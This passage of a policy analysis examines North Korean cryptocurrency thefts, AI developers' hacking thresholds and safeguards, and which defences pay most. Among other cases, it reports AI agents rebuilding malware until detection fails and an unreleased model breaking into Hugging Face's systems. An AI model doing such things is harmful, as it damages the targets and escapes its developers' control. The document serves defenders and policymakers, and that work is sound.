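| Tolerance of exposure | Low before a theft, high afterwards | The Binance thieves destroyed their traces; the FBI had already named TraderTraitor over Bybit |
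| Likely targets | Exchanges, their suppliers, and DeFi services that a few people control | Binance, Bybit and Drift |

The entry on staff is the least certain, because TraderTraitor's share of the money could reflect a division of labour as easily as a shortage of skilled people. The evidence on exposure is better. Public blame probably won't deter North Korea, which is already under heavy sanctions and has little more to lose from another FBI notice. But the thieves need secrecy while they prepare, so detecting them early is more valuable than accusing them quickly afterwards.

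North Korea's remote IT workers, who start with access but usually lack a hacker's training, need a separate threat model.

### What the developers' policies assume

The leading AI developers publish policies that set thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum found that these policies mostly share two thresholds for hacking. A model crosses one if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can complete a whole attack by itself. The policies generally set no threshold for helping skilled, well-funded groups, although the forum thinks such groups may be able to do the most harm. It suggests these groups may get less immediate value from AI and pay more attention to international norms. North Korea's record gives little support for the point about norms.

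Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for hacking. It covers "catastrophic" risks, meaning existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and even the Binance theft falls far short of that. Anthropic deals with lesser harms through its usage rules. Its separate compliance framework, written to meet a Californian law, covers hacking and sorts models into tiers. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's proposal for legislation, lists hacking as one of four catastrophic risks. The company therefore takes the danger seriously, but its main policy does not explain how it handles a group like TraderTraitor.

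Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold at which a model gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". It names no type of attacker, so it could cover a skilled state group. (Google's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, concerns people with low to medium resources.)

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to covering these thefts, because it counts a loss of more than $1 billion from a single incident as severe harm. Bybit and Binance both lost more than that. But Chainalysis attributes more than $13 billion in thefts to North Korea since 2021, and the single-incident limit leaves out about $5.2 billion of it, or some 40%, because every other theft was below $1 billion.

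The rule also requires a model to contribute "materially" to the loss, which is hard to judge when the thieves could have succeeded without it. If a model raised the yearly chance of a Binance-sized theft from 10% to 15%, it would add about $315 million a year in expected losses. Yet after any particular theft, nobody could tell whether it would have happened without the model.

Thresholds written with novices in mind can still catch models that help experts. A model that runs a whole attack gives a novice a new ability and saves an expert time, and the same test detects both. OpenAI had given a model its High rating for hacking by February 2026, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the higher Critical rating for its next system, Astra.

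OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and requires safeguards even during development for a model rated Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, after another unreleased model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

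The attacker a threat model assumes matters more when a developer designs safeguards. A novice may ask for a complete attack, which the model can refuse. But much of what an expert team wants, such as help reading unfamiliar code, is ordinary programming work that developers want their models to do.

The thresholds also give little weight to deception, which is how North Korean thefts usually start. Meta is an exception because it has a threshold for widespread economic damage through long-running fraud and scams. Google has an exploratory threshold for manipulation that could cover a model posing as a recruiter. OpenAI's manipulation category mainly concerns influence campaigns and elections.

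### How the thieves get AI, and what can stop them

US sanctions bar American companies from selling services to North Korea, but its operators have had accounts with several AI developers anyway. Developers look for such accounts and close them. Anthropic studied 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

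Closing an account interrupts the operators' work and leaves the AI developer with a record that can help other companies recognise the same people. But the operators keep what they have learned and the code they have saved, and they can switch to another supplier.

Developers can also check customers' identities before giving them access to a model's strongest hacking abilities. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, requires such checks once a model succeeds half the time at hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours. Judging by AISI's tests, the best models passed that level in spring 2026. Identity checks make access slower and riskier for an impostor, but the IT workers' success at fooling employers suggests that the checks won't stop every North Korean.

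Criminals can also use an honest customer's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key, a code that lets software use the company's account, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the customer's identity wouldn't have helped, because the account belonged to a legitimate company. The developer or the customer has to notice unusual activity on the account.

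Tighter limits on the strongest models may be working. Anthropic found no use of its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, for hacking in the cases it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers all used its weaker models, and some did so very effectively. But the stronger models were newer, fewer people had access to them for part of that period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

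None of these measures works on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The developer can't see the requests, close an account or withdraw the model. Google also notes that releasing a model's parameters may let people remove its safeguards. AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking. If that gap holds, keeping a closed model from North Korea delays the country's access to similar abilities by about half a year, which helps only if defenders use the time to prepare.

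Open-weight models also affect how developers judge the risk of their own models. Google may treat the added risk of releasing a model as low if an equally capable model is already available with weaker safeguards. This makes sense for one company, since withholding its model would change little. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Anthropic no longer promises to meet its strictest safety standards alone, and it gives a similar worry as its reason. The rules it proposes to lawmakers wouldn't fully solve this, because they would apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A smaller company could still release a dangerous open-weight model.

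### Where defence pays most

| Measure | What it reduces | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the strongest hacking models | Attackers' speed and number of attempts | Honest researchers lose access too; open-weight models catch up |
| Early access for defenders | Flaws in software and contracts | Engineers must repair what the models find |
| Stricter approval of large transfers | Money lost per theft | Customers wait; thieves may deceive the approvers |
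| Delays on withdrawals and changes of control | Money lost per theft | Emergency repairs take longer too |
| Faster freezing | Share of the money that thieves keep | Mistakes hurt innocent users; bitcoin and ether have no issuer |
| Pressure on brokers | Price that thieves get for stolen coins | Depends on governments where the brokers live |
| Limits on company AI tools | Thieves' movement inside a company | Staff get less useful tools |

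Limits on transfers probably give an exchange's money the most protection. They work whether the thieves used AI, a fake recruiter or a dishonest employee, so the exchange doesn't have to predict the next method. An hourly limit that the thieves couldn't change might have saved Binance about $6.2 billion. Gerut reports that Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike similarly advises banks that handle cryptocurrency to keep coins offline and put several controls on each transfer.

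An exchange may still decide against the limit. If its managers estimate a 1% chance each year of a loss like Binance's, the limit would reduce their expected losses by about $62 million a year. They could lose more than that in fees if impatient traders moved to a competitor. Thieves would also turn to exchanges without limits. Both problems would shrink if a regulator or an insurer imposed the same limit on all large exchanges, though some exchanges would move to countries with looser rules.

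DeFi services object more strongly to freezing than to delays. Freezing requires somebody to decide whose coins to stop, while a delay can be a fixed rule in the smart contract for every user. Drift could have set a waiting period for changes of control without giving a company any say over its users' trades. However, a delay helps only if somebody can cancel a fraudulent change before it takes effect, so the service has to trust a person or group with at least that power. Users who need to move their money during a market crash also have good reason to dislike waiting.

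Early access to AI models probably helps the developers of smart contracts and widely used software most. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI started a trusted-access programme for defenders in February 2026, with $10 million in credits for its models. A full run on AISI's simulated company network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, and at that price $10 million would pay for nearly 118,000 runs. Defenders therefore probably have enough computing, but they need engineers who can repair the flaws and a way to reach the owners of neglected software. Early access also doesn't protect employees from fake recruiters.

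Restricting the strongest models looks less effective if cryptocurrency theft is the only concern, because TraderTraitor was robbing exchanges before such models existed. But developers should also count the protection the restriction gives hospitals, governments and small companies, which can't limit data theft the way an exchange can limit hourly withdrawals. The policy does more harm if it also keeps the models from small security teams, which may struggle to prove they are trustworthy.

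Limits on a company's own AI tools are cheap by comparison, and an exchange could impose them in weeks. At Binance, such limits might have stopped the thieves or forced them to use a method with a greater risk of discovery.

Freezing stolen coins and pressuring brokers reduce what North Korea earns, even though both happen after the exchange has lost its coins. Faster freezing would have helped most in the first hour at Binance, while the thieves were still swapping stablecoins for ether. Pressure on brokers works more slowly, and the Cambodian company Huione kept sending money to Binance accounts after US authorities had acted against it. But pressure can work without closing every channel if it makes brokers demand a larger discount.

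### Banks and other states

North Korean hackers have also turned back towards traditional finance. Gerut reports that CrowdStrike found they were the most common state-backed intruders at financial firms, including consumer banks, between April 2025 and March 2026. But an intrusion doesn't always lead to theft, and the large fraudulent bank transfers in the US indictment date from 2015 to 2019.

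The threat model applies most directly to banks' growing cryptocurrency business, where a valid signature moves the money, as at an exchange. It applies less well to ordinary deposits, because other banks can still stop a payment. Brian Peretti, the former Treasury official, expects hackers to use AI to link several flaws and reach highly secured targets, according to Claims Journal. That would get them further into one bank, but not past the other banks that handle the payment.

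Other states' documented use of AI for hacking is mainly for espionage. Anthropic describes a Russian group, apparently the one known as Midnight Blizzard, that planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. People chose the targets and stepped in mainly to adjust the system.

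AI can help skilled state hackers a lot. Spies can use stolen emails almost immediately, without having to launder or sell them, so AI that speeds up break-ins may do more for Russian intelligence than for North Korea's treasury. Threat models for the two countries should therefore differ, even if their hackers use the same AI.

The Anthropic report also describes a closer parallel to North Korea's methods. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The Bybit thieves also got in through a supplier, but they then had to get a transfer signed.

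### Signs that a bottleneck has moved

Several narrow measures would reveal more about AI's effect than the yearly total of stolen money.

| What to watch | Recent level | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean teams that steal more than $100 million in one theft | At least two in 2026 | More teams: expert skill is less scarce |
| Time from reaching key staff to taking the money | Nine days at Binance | Much less: AI or practice is speeding up work inside the target |
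| Very large thefts that begin with a software flaw instead of deception | None confirmed among the four largest of 2026 | Several: finding flaws no longer holds the thieves back |
| Fake recruiters who keep up long conversations in many languages | Gemini requests for Spanish messages | A sharp rise: operators' time matters less |
| Stolen coins laundered per day | Roughly $30 million to $80 million after Binance | Much more: laundering capacity has grown |
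| Stolen coins still waiting for a buyer | $2.35 billion in known addresses on 20 November | A growing pile after each theft: cash-out has become the main limit |

Most of these changes could also come from more staff or better training. AI developers' records would be better evidence of AI's role than an attack's complexity, since Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of who is behind an attack. With those records, investigators could see which tasks the thieves gave to AI and check whether those tasks took less time than in earlier cases.
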